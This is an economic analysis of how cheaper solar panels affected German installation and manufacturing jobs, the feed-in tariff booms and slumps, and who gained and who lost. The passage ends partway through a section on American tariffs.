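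The Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in the 1960s, is the rise in the relative price of work that does not get more productive. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but hairdressers' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or people would leave the trade. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with factory goods. Solar installation can likewise become expensive compared with the panels if factories keep improving while fitting a panel to a roof takes as long as ever.

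In the formula, the Baumol effect raises both 1 − s, the share of the cost that does not come from panels, and the wage, which has so far stayed constant. In Angrist's version, a 1 percent rise in wages lowers the demand for labour by s × σ + (1 − s) × η percent. With σ = 0, η = 2 and a panel share of 20 percent, demand falls by 1.6 percent, while a 1 percent fall in the panel price raises it by only 0.4 percent. Panels would therefore have to get about 4 percent cheaper to make up for every 1 percent rise in wages. With a panel share of 60 percent, a price fall of less than 1 percent would be enough.

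These numbers exaggerate the effect of wages, because the example treats everything except panels as labour. In large German projects, installation makes up only about 15 percent of the investment. At that share, and with η still at 2, a 1 percent rise in installers' pay would reduce their work by about 0.3 percent. Still, as panels get cheaper, wages make up a larger share of a system's price, so the panel price affects it less.

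### Scarce workers and incomplete savings

If installation companies can't find more workers, cheaper panels raise wages instead of employment. In the extreme case, there are no additional installers to hire. If panels again make up 20 percent of the cost and wages the rest, halving the panel price saves 0.1 on a system that used to cost 1. Customers want more systems at the lower price, so companies compete for the existing installers and bid up wages until the system costs 1 again. Wages rise by 12.5 percent, from 0.8 to 0.9 per system, and the number of jobs stays the same.

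Most cases should fall between the extremes of a fixed number of installers and constant wages. If every 1 percent rise in pay attracts 1 percent more workers, a 10 percent fall in the panel price raises both pay and employment by about 1.5 percent. At constant wages, employment alone would rise by 4 percent. A scarcity of workers therefore benefits existing installers but leaves fewer new jobs for people hoping to enter the solar industry.

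The formula also assumes that customers get the full benefit of cheaper panels. Installers with few competitors might keep some of the savings as profit. Gillingham and Tsvetanov found that about 84 percent of Connecticut's incentives reached customers. In Houde and Wang's simulations, each dollar of tariffs raised the final price by $1.16 because manufacturers and installers had market power. Full pass-through therefore looks like a reasonable approximation, though the American evidence does not show how German installers behave.

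### Buyers who wait

The "deflation effect", in which buyers wait for lower prices, also depends on the panels' share of the system's cost. Suppose a homeowner can buy a system for 10,000 euros today and expects it to save 800 euros a year. If panels make up 60 percent of the cost and get 15 percent cheaper every year, the same system will cost 900 euros less next year, which is more than the 800 euros the homeowner loses by waiting. If panels make up only 20 percent of the cost, waiting saves only 300 euros, and the homeowner is better off buying now. Waiting should therefore have been a bigger problem when panels were expensive than it is today.

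Expected subsidy cuts have the opposite effect, encouraging people to buy sooner. Von Ditfurth and Rausch found only one large spike in German home installations in ten years of data, in mid-2012, just before a steep cut in the feed-in tariff. Their estimates of homeowners' sensitivity to price were similar whether or not they included the option to postpone. In Connecticut, Gillingham and Tsvetanov found little sign that customers were weighing buying now against buying later.

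So there isn't much evidence that waiting held back demand for years. But the timing of purchases can still distort estimates of η. When people rush to buy before a price rise, many of them would have bought a system later anyway, so sales drop afterwards. A researcher who counts the rush as new demand will overestimate how much extra work a permanent price cut would create.

Subsidies also matter because the elasticity describes how customers respond to a price change when everything else stays the same, but Germany's feed-in tariff was changing too. Gerarden shows that German panel sales fell after the second quarter of 2012 as the tariff came down, although panels kept getting cheaper until early 2013. Gerarden also estimates that without subsidies, customers worldwide would have installed 51 percent less solar between 2010 and 2015, even before counting the innovation that the subsidies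 encouraged. In 2025, German sales of home systems fell by 28 percent despite cheap panels, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Demand for home PV slows in Germany*.

A lower purchase price has an advantage over a higher tariff because homeowners get the benefit immediately. Von Ditfurth and Rausch estimate that homeowners valued each euro of future benefits at only 67 cents, even after normal discounting for the delay. A system that gets 1,000 euros cheaper could therefore make up for the loss of about 1,500 euros in future tariff income. Falling panel prices can offset a fairly large subsidy cut, but only if they fall fast enough.

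### Faster installation

Houde and Wang cite evidence that installers learn by doing, which lowers installation costs as they complete more systems. Panels have also become more efficient in the past ten years, so a roof needs about a third fewer of them to produce the same power, and installers have fewer to carry up.

This changes the condition for job growth. Suppose panels make up 20 percent of a system's cost, labour makes up the rest, and each system now needs 10 percent less labour. The system becomes 8 percent cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by about 18 percent and total labour by 6 percent. With Connecticut's elasticity of 0.65, sales rise by less than 6 percent and total labour falls by 5 percent. For small changes with σ = 0, employment grows only if the elasticity η is greater than 1/(1 − s), where s is the panels' share of cost. Here that threshold is 1.25.

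Cheaper panels create installation work if demand rises at all when prices fall, but faster installation creates it only if demand is fairly elastic. Because panels get cheaper and installation gets faster at the same time, installed gigawatts can grow much faster than the number of installers.

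## What happened to installation and service jobs

Germany installed 7.6 GW of solar panels in both 2012 and 2022, but solar energy supported about 126,300 jobs in the country in 2012 and only about 81,200 in 2022. These estimates come from the research institute GWS, and Fingerhut and Wink extend the series to 2025.

| Year | Solar jobs | New capacity (GW) | Investment (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
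| 2000 | 8,800 | under 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2011 | 156,700 | 7.5 | 16.9 |
| 2012 | 126,300 | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| 2013 | 70,200 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 2017 | 39,900 | about 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 81,200 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 107,800 | 15.4 | 19.0 |
| 2024 | 96,200 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 2025 | 88,200 | about 17.5 | 15.2 |

The job and investment figures include solar thermal collectors, which supported only 3,500 jobs in 2025. Capacity figures from 2022 onwards come from *Photovoltaik-Zubau im Jahr 2025 auf Vorjahresniveau* (2025), by the industry association BSW-Solar. Other counts for the last two years are up to a gigawatt lower. The 2017 capacity figure is an average for 2014 to 2018, derived from Wirth's average of 1.9 GW a year for 2013 to 2018.

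### What counts as a solar job

The GWS series measures gross employment, meaning all the jobs that solar energy supports, without subtracting jobs lost elsewhere. Nobody counts these people one by one. An electrician who installs solar panels on Monday and rewires a kitchen on Tuesday appears in official statistics simply as an electrician, so researchers have to work backwards from spending. They start with the demand that reaches companies in Germany:

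domestic demand = investment − imported equipment + exports + operation and maintenance

They then trace this demand through the supply chain with an input-output table, which records how much each sector buys from every other sector. Total output is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is domestic demand by sector, A holds the purchases per euro of output, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying each sector's output by its workers per euro of output gives the number of jobs.

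Suppose installers buy 40 cents' worth of German supplies for every euro of work, and suppliers spend 25 cents of every euro they receive on further German supplies. An order worth 1 million euros then creates about 530,000 euros of business for suppliers (0.4 million + 0.1 million + 0.025 million and so on). If installers employ 8 people per million euros and suppliers employ 5, the order supports 8 direct jobs and almost 3 indirect ones.

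This is why gross employment is so much larger than the number of people in panel factories. Eurofound counted about 10,200 solar manufacturing jobs in early 2012, less than a tenth of that year's gross total. The rest includes suppliers, wholesalers, planners, installers, maintenance workers and exporters of other components. In 2011, German factories made 3.1 GW of panels but 13.3 GW of inverters, according to O'Sullivan, Edler and colleagues (2012), in *Bruttobeschäftigung durch erneuerbare Energien in Deutschland im Jahr 2011*. Germany installed only 7.5 GW that year, so a large share of the inverters must have gone abroad.

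O'Sullivan and colleagues attributed 103,300 of the photovoltaic jobs in 2011 to new systems and exports, and 7,600 to operation and maintenance. For 2025, Fingerhut and Wink separated new systems from exports, but only for renewable energy as a whole. In their split, 46.5 percent of jobs depended on new systems in Germany, 19.3 percent on exports and 21 percent on operation and maintenance. Most of the rest involved supplying biomass and biofuels.

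The estimates can change a lot after publication. O'Sullivan and colleagues put photovoltaic employment in 2011 at 110,900, but the figure in the current series is 142,700. Their first estimate left out most of the work of building machines for solar factories, which had supported roughly 31,000 jobs in 2009, and adding it later may explain much of the revision. The 2023 total for all renewables has also been revised upward, from 406,300 in Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator*, a page from the German Environment Agency, to 420,400. A newer version of the page counts only direct jobs in the industry, but the agency finds that the different methods agree on the basic trends. A change of a few thousand solar jobs from one year to the next therefore means little, but the loss of more than half of all solar jobs between 2011 and 2013 is too large to be a result of the method.

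### Why installations boomed

Grid operators had to connect every new solar installation and buy its electricity at the feed-in tariff, and they passed the extra cost on to consumers through a surcharge. Each installation kept its rate for 20 years, so later cuts to the tariff affected only future buyers, whom installers depended on for work.

Whether it made sense to buy depended on the gap between the tariff and the cost of a system. Buchheim, Watzinger and Wilhelm (2019), in *Job Creation in Tight and Slack Labor Markets*, calculate this for each year. A simplified version of their formula is

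gain = (yearly output × tariff − yearly upkeep) × annuity factor − purchase price

The annuity factor converts 20 years of annual payments into their value at the time of purchase, and is about 12.5 at 5 percent interest. Suppose one kilowatt of panels produces 900 kilowatt-hours a year and annual upkeep costs 1 percent of the purchase price. In 2000, the tariff was 50.62 cents per kilowatt-hour and a system cost about 7,000 euros per kilowatt. The buyer therefore lost about 2,200 euros per kilowatt, so many early buyers must have had reasons other than profit.

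The government raised the tariff to 57.4 cents in 2004, with yearly reductions for new systems after that. Rooftop installations reached 600 MW that year, more than in all previous years combined. By 2006, the tariff was back to about 51 cents, but a system cost only about 5,000 euros per kilowatt, so the same calculation gives a gain of about 100 euros.

Then costs fell much faster than the government lowered the tariff. In 2011 a rooftop system cost only about 2,000 euros per kilowatt, and at the 2006 tariff buyers would have gained about 3,500 euros on each 2,000 they spent. Buchheim and colleagues find that the steep fall in costs in 2009 made solar very profitable. Rooftop installations peaked at 5,000 MW in 2010, when investment in them reached 0.6 percent of Germany's GDP.

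Cheaper equipment did create work for installers, as is usually said of the German case, but it did so by making an existing subsidy far more generous than the government had intended. In 2009, solar growth was more than three times the environment ministry's forecast, and much of the cost ended up on electricity bills.

### The tariff cuts and the slump

In July 2010, the government cut the tariff substantially and stopped supporting new systems on farmland. In 2012, it cut support by up to another 30 percent and decided to end it once Germany had 52 GW of solar. Installations fell from 7.6 GW in 2012 to 3.3 GW in 2013, then averaged about 1.6 GW a year until 2018. Fachagentur Wind und Solar (2025), a German information agency for wind and solar energy, also links the slowdown to the 2012 change and notes that yearly additions did not return to their earlier level until 2022.

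A solar power system cost less in 2013 than at the height of the boom, but it also earned less, and buyers cared about the difference between cost and income. Yearly solar investment fell from a peak of 20.6 billion euros in 2010 to 2.2 billion in 2014.

The timing of the job losses helps separate the effects of the factory crisis from those of the collapse in installations. Solar employment fell by 30,400 between 2011 and 2012, even though Germany installed slightly more solar in 2012 than in 2011, so those losses probably came mainly from manufacturers and their suppliers. O'Sullivan and colleagues had warned in March 2012 that the manufacturers' financial trouble would start to affect employment that year. Employment fell by another 56,100 in 2013, when installations dropped by more than half. Eurofound counted only about 4,200 job losses at solar factories between early 2012 and early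 2013, so most of the 2013 losses must have been at suppliers, installers and other businesses.

There are no separate figures for installers, but their numbers can be roughly estimated. According to the EuPD Research study that Wirth cites, installing one gigawatt took about 4,650 full-time workers in 2018. At that rate, installation employed about 35,000 people in 2012, 15,000 in 2013 and 7,500 in an average year from 2014 to 2018. By this estimate, almost four in five installation jobs disappeared while panels kept getting cheaper. The real losses were probably larger, because panels were less efficient in 2012 and workers had to mount more of them for the same output.

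Fingerhut and Wink still think the slump hurt manufacturing most, especially in eastern Germany, where much of the industry was based. They report that only some of the laid-off factory workers found other jobs in solar, because the whole industry was shrinking. A cell maker laid off in 2013 could not easily become an installer, since installers were losing work too. In the affected regions, replacement jobs were often in services and logistics, with worse conditions than factory work.

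Maintenance jobs were much steadier. Operation and maintenance jobs for all German renewables grew from 57,100 in 2011 to 81,300 in 2017, while jobs in new systems and exports fell from 304,400 to 169,500. A solar system needs inspections and repairs even when nobody is buying new ones. However, maintaining a system involves much less work than building it. Wirth puts yearly running costs at 1 to 2 percent of the original investment, so upkeep takes decades to add up to even a third of that investment.

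### The second boom

Installations began to recover in the late 2010s, then rose from 5.7 GW in 2021 to 15.4 GW in 2023. Solar employment grew from 61,300 to 107,800 over the same two years.

Cheaper equipment cannot have started this surge. The average cost of a German solar system rose 16 percent, from 912 euros per kilowatt in 2021 to 1,057 in 2022 (Ulrich, Edler and Ahlert 2024, *Fachkräftebedarf für den zukünftigen EE-Ausbau*), yet installations grew by a third in 2022. In 2023 costs fell by an assumed 5 percent for systems on buildings and 10 percent for those on open ground, and installations doubled. Demand would have to be extremely sensitive to price for such small cuts to explain that growth.

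A 2021 law set a target of 100 GW of solar by 2030, and the next government raised it to 215 GW. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the cut in Russian gas deliveries pushed up energy prices, which gave households a reason largely unrelated to the tariff to buy panels.

Homeowners now gain much more from using their solar electricity than from selling it. In the first half of 2026, owners of small rooftop systems that also supplied the household earned at most 7.78 cents per kilowatt-hour for power they fed into the grid, while a typical household paid 37.2 cents for power it bought. If each kilowatt of panels again produces 900 kilowatt-hours a year, and the household uses 30 percent of this itself, which is typical without a battery, it saves about 100 euros a year per kilowatt on its bill and earns about 49 euros from selling the rest. The 30 percent it uses therefore provides about two thirds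 of the financial benefit.

As a result, demand depended less on the tariff than in the first boom and more on electricity prices. The long fall in equipment costs still mattered, because 149 euros a year would be a poor return on a system that cost 5,000 euros per kilowatt.

### More panels, fewer jobs

Germany installed about 14 percent more solar capacity in 2025 than in 2023, yet photovoltaic employment fell by 17 percent, from 102,200 to 84,700. Jobs per gigawatt installed therefore fell by about 27 percent. A separate count by the industry association SolarPower Europe, reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *EU solar jobs headed to first decrease in decade*, shows German solar jobs falling from 154,000 in 2023 to 128,000 in 2024, while installations rose from 15.1 to 17.2 GW.

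Fingerhut and Wink give two main explanations. Investment in photovoltaics fell by 15 percent because panels became much cheaper, and a larger share of the equipment came from abroad after German mass production of panels ended. Inverter exports and maintenance only partly made up for this.

Imports can explain only part of the decline. Germany had few panel factories left by 2024, and the closure of Meyer Burger's plant in Freiberg eliminated 400 jobs, compared with a total decline of 17,500. Even if several supplier jobs were lost for every factory job, most of the decline would remain unexplained.

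The link between cheaper panels and lost jobs is also less obvious than it seems. If an imported panel costs 100 euros less, investment and imports both fall by 100 euros, so domestic demand in the GWS formula stays the same and German workers should lose nothing. But dealers and installers often charge a markup on the equipment they sell. Buchheim and colleagues report that installers' markups on panels and components made up about 10 percent of a system's total cost in the years they studied. If the markup is a percentage of the equipment price, a cheaper panel brings the installer less money for the same work, and some of the jobs that money supported may disappear.

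The type of system has probably mattered as well, because large solar parks on open ground need far less work per gigawatt than thousands of small roofs. Ulrich and colleagues estimate that a ground-mounted system cost about 630 euros per kilowatt in 2023, compared with 1,190 for one on a building, so moving 1 GW from roofs to fields reduces investment by about 560 million euros. They cite a forecast that ground-mounted systems would rise from about 30 percent of new capacity to more than 50 percent by 2026. Rooftop solar's share of the EU solar workforce has already fallen, from 73 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2024, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Sales of home systems in Germany dropped by more than a quarter in 2025, so local electricians will have lost more work than one would infer from the national installation figures.

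Some of the measured decline could also come from the method. The GWS model estimates jobs from spending, so a price cut can look like a loss of work if the researchers are slow to update their cost assumptions. They do try to update them, but they have to estimate how much of each euro stays in Germany. The industry association BSW-Solar, whose figure Wirth cites, puts photovoltaic employment in 2025 at more than 100,000, well above the GWS estimate.

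In 2011, during the first boom, system prices fell by 24 percent and photovoltaic investment fell by about a quarter, although Germany installed slightly more than in 2010. Yet O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated that employment rose a little, from 107,800 to 110,900. German factories were still producing more panels each year, and companies accepted lower profits before they cut staff. In 2025, by contrast, Germany had little panel production left to expand, and solar companies had been through two years of falling investment.

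### How much work a gigawatt takes

Making 10 GW of panels a year takes an estimated 7,500 workers, or 0.75 per megawatt, and installing them takes an estimated 46,500, or 4.65 per megawatt. If installations fell from 10 GW a year to 5 GW, about half of the installers would have no work, even though the country's total solar capacity would still be growing.

The factory number is Fraunhofer ISE's calculation for a modern plant, which needs far fewer workers per megawatt than the factories that Germany lost. In early 2012, about 10,200 people worked in German solar manufacturing, and the country had made 3.1 GW of panels the year before. That is about 3.3 workers per megawatt, more than four times as many as in the modern plant. Rebuilding the industry to its old output would therefore bring back far fewer jobs than it once had.

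At 0.75 workers per megawatt, factories that could supply all of Germany's yearly demand would employ about 13,000 people. Fully European panels would cost around 1.75 billion euros more a year, or roughly 135,000 euros for each of these jobs. This would be an expensive way to create jobs, although suppliers would also add some, and a government might still consider it worthwhile for the sake of secure supplies.

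The installation figure of 4.65 workers per megawatt is probably too high for today. At that rate, the 17.5 GW that Germany installed in 2025 would have required about 81,000 installers, leaving fewer than 4,000 of the 84,700 photovoltaic jobs in the GWS series for maintenance, inverter factories and everyone else. Installation must have become faster or shifted toward big solar parks, and probably both.

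Installation still provides far more jobs than manufacturing. But the size of that gap depends on a figure from 2018, when Germany was installing little solar capacity and small rooftop systems made up much of the market. A country that gives up its factories because of that figure may find that the remaining work needs fewer people every year.

### Would installers have had other jobs?

A solar company that hires an electrician creates a solar job, but it may leave a building company short of an electrician. Gross employment figures include the new solar job but don't account for the building company's shortage. Measuring how many additional jobs solar created requires data on total employment in the places where people installed panels.

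Buchheim and colleagues used data on all German solar installations from 2000 to 2012, when the country built 1.26 million rooftop systems at a cost of 64 billion euros. Their main analysis covers 400 counties from 2003 to 2012 and systems smaller than 500 kW. For each county and year, they compare new solar capacity with the number of residents in regular employment, leaving out civil servants and the self-employed.

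The difficulty is that a prosperous county might have both more solar and more jobs, without one causing the other. The study deals with this in several steps:

1. It compares each county with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as wealth or the local mix of industries.
2. It compares counties only with others of the same type, urban or rural, in the same state and year, which removes the effects of national booms and state policies.
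3. It adjusts for population growth and for the number of new buildings, since construction could affect both solar and employment.
4. It relies on the fact that most of the remaining variation comes from sunshine, suitable roof space, the national tariff and world panel prices, none of which depends much on the local job market.

On average, each additional megawatt created about 20 jobs that lasted for one year, but the number varied with local unemployment. An additional megawatt created 37 jobs when a county's unemployment in the previous year had been above its own average for the period, but only 3 when it had been below, a number statistically indistinguishable from zero.

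Most counties had high unemployment before 2008 and low unemployment afterwards, so the link between unemployment and job gains could instead reflect installation becoming more efficient over time. The study therefore also compares different counties in the same year. Counties with more unemployment than their state's average gained 38 jobs per megawatt, while those with less gained 13. Improvements in technology cannot explain that difference, because all counties had access to the same technology at the same time.

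This second comparison is less robust than the first. When the study compares counties only with the average for their own type in the same state, the figures are 24 and 20, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is in the same direction in every version, but its size depends a good deal on the definition of a weak job market.

Buchheim and colleagues also ran a version that uses only the part of solar growth that can be predicted from local sunshine, roof space and national profitability. This guards against other influences, such as a local bank that lends freely to both homeowners and businesses. The estimates are still higher when unemployment is high, but they become much larger overall, at 148 jobs per megawatt when unemployment is high and 23 when it is low. These numbers are hard to believe. A megawatt cost about 3.1 million euros, and only about a third of that stayed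 in the local economy, so 148 jobs would mean roughly 7,000 euros of local spending per job. An estimate of 37 jobs would mean close to 30,000 euros per job, which is far more realistic.

### Where the workers came from

The study considers three explanations for why solar created fewer jobs when unemployment was low. Installers might have used more machines, but the only real option was a lift that raises panels onto the roof, and people still had to mount and wire them. Installers might also have hired workers from neighbouring counties, but solar growth in one county had no measurable effect on employment in surrounding counties. That leaves crowding-out, in which solar companies hire people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

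Employment by industry supports this explanation, at least in part. When unemployment was high, each megawatt created about 18 jobs in industries that install solar, such as electrical work, and another 8 in local services such as shops, restaurants and banks. When unemployment was low, the numbers were 3 and 4. If installers had switched to machines, that would not explain why restaurants hired fewer people too. Still, the study infers crowding-out by ruling out other explanations, and it did not follow workers from one employer to another.

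Because of crowding-out, the boom probably created fewer jobs than the gross figures. The 600 MW of rooftop solar installed in 2004, when unemployment was high in most counties, created about 22,000 jobs, or 37 per megawatt. In 2010, when unemployment was mostly low, 5,000 MW created about 15,000 jobs, or 3 per megawatt. The estimate for periods of low unemployment is imprecise and is also compatible with about 10 jobs per megawatt, or 50,000 in total. Even that is only about a third of the 151,600 gross solar jobs in 2010, although the comparison is loose because the gross figure includes jobs at factories that supplied the whole country and foreign customers.

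Crowding-out is not necessarily bad for an individual worker. An electrician may leave a building company for a solar company because it pays better. But the gain is then a higher wage for someone who already had a job, as one would expect when cheap panels raise demand for installers who are in short supply.

### Gross and net jobs

Even the county study does not measure the net effect on Germany as a whole. Consumers across the country paid for solar tariffs through the surcharge, which left them less money to spend on other things. Comparing counties in the same year cannot detect this loss of spending, because it affected every county. Wirth estimates that supporting solar electricity through 2020 cost a total of about 100 billion euros, after subtracting what the power sold for. Since July 2022, the government has paid for the support from public funds instead of a surcharge on electricity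 bills.

Solar power also replaces some coal, oil and gas, and those industries lose jobs as a result. The Umweltbundesamt acknowledges these losses but cites model studies in which a larger share of renewable energy still increases total employment. That result covers wind, biomass and heat pumps as well as solar. German wind companies export turbines and make many of the parts in Germany, so renewables as a whole could increase employment even if solar systems built with imported panels have a smaller effect, or none.

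## Who gained and who lost from cheap panels

Even if solar power created few additional jobs in Germany as a whole, cheap panels made some people richer and others poorer. Whether this was worthwhile depends partly on whether the people who lost also shared in the gains.

### The factory workers

Companies had built their solar factories mostly in eastern Germany, where labour was cheap. An investment agency in eastern Brandenburg advertised staff costs a third below western German levels, and Saxony advertised wages 25.6 percent below the national average (Boewe and Schulten 2013, *Das Licht geht aus im „Solar Valley“*, a feature in the magazine of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation). Regulators also let companies run twelve-hour shifts, which the American panel maker First Solar had brought from Ohio.

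These were not especially good industrial jobs, but the towns around the plants had few others. First Solar closed its factory in Frankfurt (Oder), on the Polish border, at the end of 2012 and dismissed 1,244 people. According to a European Commission statement carried by EU Reporter, unemployment in the wider area immediately rose by 4 percentage points. In February 2013 the rate there was 11.3 percent, compared with 7.4 percent nationally. The Commission also said there were few alternative jobs within 200 kilometres, which is hard to believe because Berlin is less than 100 kilometres away. Germany was applying for EU aid at the time and had a reason to make the situation sound bleak.

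Bosch's exit affected 3,000 employees, most of them in two smaller towns. About 2,000 worked in Arnstadt and 700 in Prenzlau, according to a 2013 paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Aleo Solar, the Bosch subsidiary with the Prenzlau plant, later dismissed 657 people, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2014)726* (2014). Unemployment in the region was around 16 percent. In the European Parliament's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*, members regretted the high risk of long-term unemployment and wanted workers to look for jobs in other regions.

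Counts of dismissals probably understate the job losses. Bosch told Boewe and Schulten that it had made no compulsory redundancies in Arnstadt, although several hundred people had already left. A mechanic at the plant said that nearly all of them had been on fixed-term contracts, which Bosch could let run out.

### Where they went next

Fingerhut and Wink repeat the usual account that laid-off solar workers ended up in services and logistics on worse terms, but their only source is a journalistic feature by Boewe and Schulten, not a survey of workers. The feature describes new warehouses built by companies such as Zalando and DHL along the motorway near Arnstadt. Its comparison of pay comes from the mechanic, who spoke anonymously and still worked at the Bosch plant. He thought logistics might make up for the lost factory jobs, but at much lower wages. That is plausible, since warehouses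 rarely pay as well as Bosch, but one person's expectation doesn't show what happened to thousands of people.

Results from the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps pay for retraining and job searches after mass layoffs, are more encouraging. EU Reporter's *European Globalization Adjustment Fund (EGF)* (2025) reports that about eight in ten of the workers it assisted found new jobs. That figure covers more than 5,300 people from many industries, in final reports that governments submitted in 2023 and 2024. Solar workers in eastern Germany were looking for work a decade earlier, in regions with high unemployment, so they may well have done worse. The re-employment rate also doesn't distinguish badly paid jobs from good ones. To find out how the solar workers fared, researchers would need wage records that follow them from the factory to whatever they did next.

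### Why few became installers

Installing panels has little in common with making them, though it was the obvious next job for a dismissed panel maker. Operators at the Bosch plant learned the work in nine months, including four months as interns on the production line. One former operator described the job as loading a machine, watching it, unloading it and calling a colleague when a red light came on. Installers work on roofs and need a qualified electrician to connect the system. An electrician's apprenticeship in Germany takes three and a half years.

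Installation work is also spread across the country, while factory work was concentrated in a few towns. At 4.65 installers per megawatt, employing all 1,244 people whom First Solar dismissed in Frankfurt (Oder) would have required about 270 MW of new solar a year. That was 8 percent of everything Germany installed in 2013, and the town has only about 60,000 residents. Workers could have moved elsewhere for installation work, but installers there were also losing their jobs in 2013.

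Installers may also earn less than factory workers. In *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026) use American pay figures that work out to about $60,000 a year for a manufacturing job and $46,000 for a solar installer. The manufacturing figure is an average for all American factories, because the researchers had no separate pay data for solar manufacturing. In eastern Germany, where solar factories paid below the national average, the gap could have been smaller, or installers could have earned more than factory workers.

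So most of the people who lost from cheap panels did not gain from the installation boom. Some factory workers found other jobs in solar, but the typical beneficiary of the boom probably already worked in a building trade. Buchheim and colleagues' evidence of crowding-out is consistent with this.

### Shareholders, lenders and taxpayers

Investors lost far more money than the workers did, although they could usually afford it better. Boewe and Schulten report that financial experts' estimates of the private capital destroyed in the collapse range from 30 to 50 billion euros. These estimates probably include falling share prices. If so, part of the loss was a transfer between investors, because those who sold shares at the peak profited at the expense of those who bought them.

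Some workers lost their jobs and their savings. *Der Photovoltaik-Standort in Deutschland* (Voß, 2010), a study commissioned by the Hans Böckler Foundation, reports that solar companies gave their staff share options unusually often. Few companies had works councils, which represent German employees in negotiations over layoffs, until the 2008 financial crisis prompted staff in many places to elect them.

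Taxpayers had invested in the factories too. Brandenburg, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia together paid 405 million euros from a regional development programme to wind and solar companies, mostly solar. Public money sometimes covered a third of the cost of a new site. For First Solar's plant in Frankfurt (Oder), the authorities approved 45.5 million euros in 2006 to create 400 jobs, according to a database of large job gains and losses across the EU. The plant eventually employed three times as many people, but it closed about six years after the approval.

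### Roof owners

Homeowners who bought solar systems around 2010 did very well because costs had fallen faster than the tariff. Many of them will be paid at the old rates until about 2030.

Today's buyers gain less. Wirth puts the cost of electricity from small roof systems at 6 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour over their lifetime, including financing. If a 5 kW system produces 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year and the household uses 30 percent of that, it avoids buying 1,350 kilowatt-hours at 37.2 cents each and sells the other 3,150 at 7.78 cents. At a cost of 6 cents, the owner gains about 480 euros a year. At 14 cents, the owner loses money on every kilowatt-hour sold and gains only about 120 euros a year overall. The true figures are slightly lower because the 37.2 cents include a fixed charge that solar panels do not reduce.

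To make money from rooftop panels, a person needs to own a roof and usually needs savings or a bank loan. Many of the people who paid for the feed-in tariff had neither.

### Electricity customers

The surcharge on German electricity bills covered the gap between the feed-in tariff and the market price. For solar alone, this gap rose steeply until 2014 and then settled at 9 to 11 billion euros a year. Ten billion euros a year is an average of about 120 euros per person.

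The government largely exempted energy-intensive companies from the surcharge, and by 2021 these exemptions covered 44 percent of industrial electricity use. Households and smaller businesses paid more as a result, and households also paid 19 percent value-added tax on the surcharge. A tenant with no roof for panels paid the same rate as a homeowner for each kilowatt-hour from the grid.

Much of this cost came from old systems, which people had bought when panels were expensive and which had locked in high tariffs. Cheap panels did not cause most of it, though they added to it by encouraging a rush of installations before the government lowered the tariff. But they also let the government cut support for new systems by 80 to 90 percent between 2000 and 2026, so each additional gigawatt now costs the public much less.

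Customers also gained from lower wholesale prices. Solar plants have almost no running costs, so on sunny days they push the most expensive gas plants out of the market, and the price for all electricity falls. A study for the solar industry association BSW-Solar, cited by Wirth, estimates that wholesale prices in 2024 would have been 15 percent higher without solar, and that customers saved 6.1 billion euros. That is more than half of the annual support cost, but the saving cannot simply be subtracted from that cost. Most of it comes at the expense of other power producers, and lower prices also widen the gap between the tariff and the market price, which the public has to cover.

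### Buyers abroad

German customers helped pay for the early growth of an industry that now mostly serves other countries. Germany had about 118 GW of solar at the end of 2025, less than 4 percent of all the panels manufacturers had ever shipped. Buyers elsewhere got most of the benefit of lower prices without paying for expensive early systems.

Sunny countries gained the most from each panel. According to Wirth, developers have offered solar power for as little as 1.12 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in Portugal and 0.87 in Saudi Arabia. The lowest winning bid in a German auction was 3.55 cents. Globally, the German surcharge may have been one of the more useful subsidies of its time, but a household in Frankfurt (Oder) received only a tiny part of the benefit.

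### Why a total gain does not compensate the losers

Suppose imported panels save 1,000 households 2,000 euros each, while 20 factory workers lose 50,000 euros each in future earnings. The households gain 2 million euros and the workers lose 1 million, so the households could compensate the workers in full and still keep half of their savings. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do.

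Nothing in the market makes households that gain from cheap panels compensate the workers who lose their jobs. The households receive their gain automatically through a lower price. The workers have no claim on that money, and their former employer owes them at most severance pay. They are compensated only if a government taxes some of the gain and passes it on to them. Growth elsewhere in the economy can help by creating jobs, but those jobs may be in the wrong place, require different skills or pay less.

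The EU set up the Globalisation Adjustment Fund to reconcile the long-term benefits of open trade with its short-term harm to workers, especially the most vulnerable, according to the European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2015 and 2016* (2017). The amounts are small. pv magazine's *European Commission seeks EUR 2.3 million adjustment fund* (2013) reports that the EU proposed 2.3 million euros for 875 former First Solar workers, which is about 2,600 euros each. For Aleo Solar, the European Parliament and EU governments approved 1.09 million euros, or about 1,700 euros for each person dismissed.

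Germany added its own money to these programmes, and many of the workers could claim ordinary unemployment benefits. Even so, First Solar had been offered about twenty times as much public money to open its plant as the EU offered the workers after it closed. The fund pays only for measures such as training and job-search help, not for lost wages. A worker who moves from a factory to a lower-paid warehouse job therefore counts as a success but bears the whole loss of pay.

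### American tariffs

Governments can also try to prevent the losses by taxing imported panels. Because a tariff makes panels more expensive, its effects are a good test of who gained from low prices.

The American tariffs began after SolarWorld, a German company that was then the largest provider of solar panels in the United States, asked the government in October 2011 for duties on its Chinese competitors. Houde and Wang report that a year later the government set anti-dumping duties of 18 to 250 percent, plus about 15 percent to offset Chinese subsidies. China retaliated with tariffs on American polysilicon. The American duties covered only panels with Chinese cells, so manufacturers switched to cells from Taiwan until a second round of duties in 2014 closed that loophole. In February 2018 the government added a 30 percent tariff on cells and panels from nearly all major exporters.

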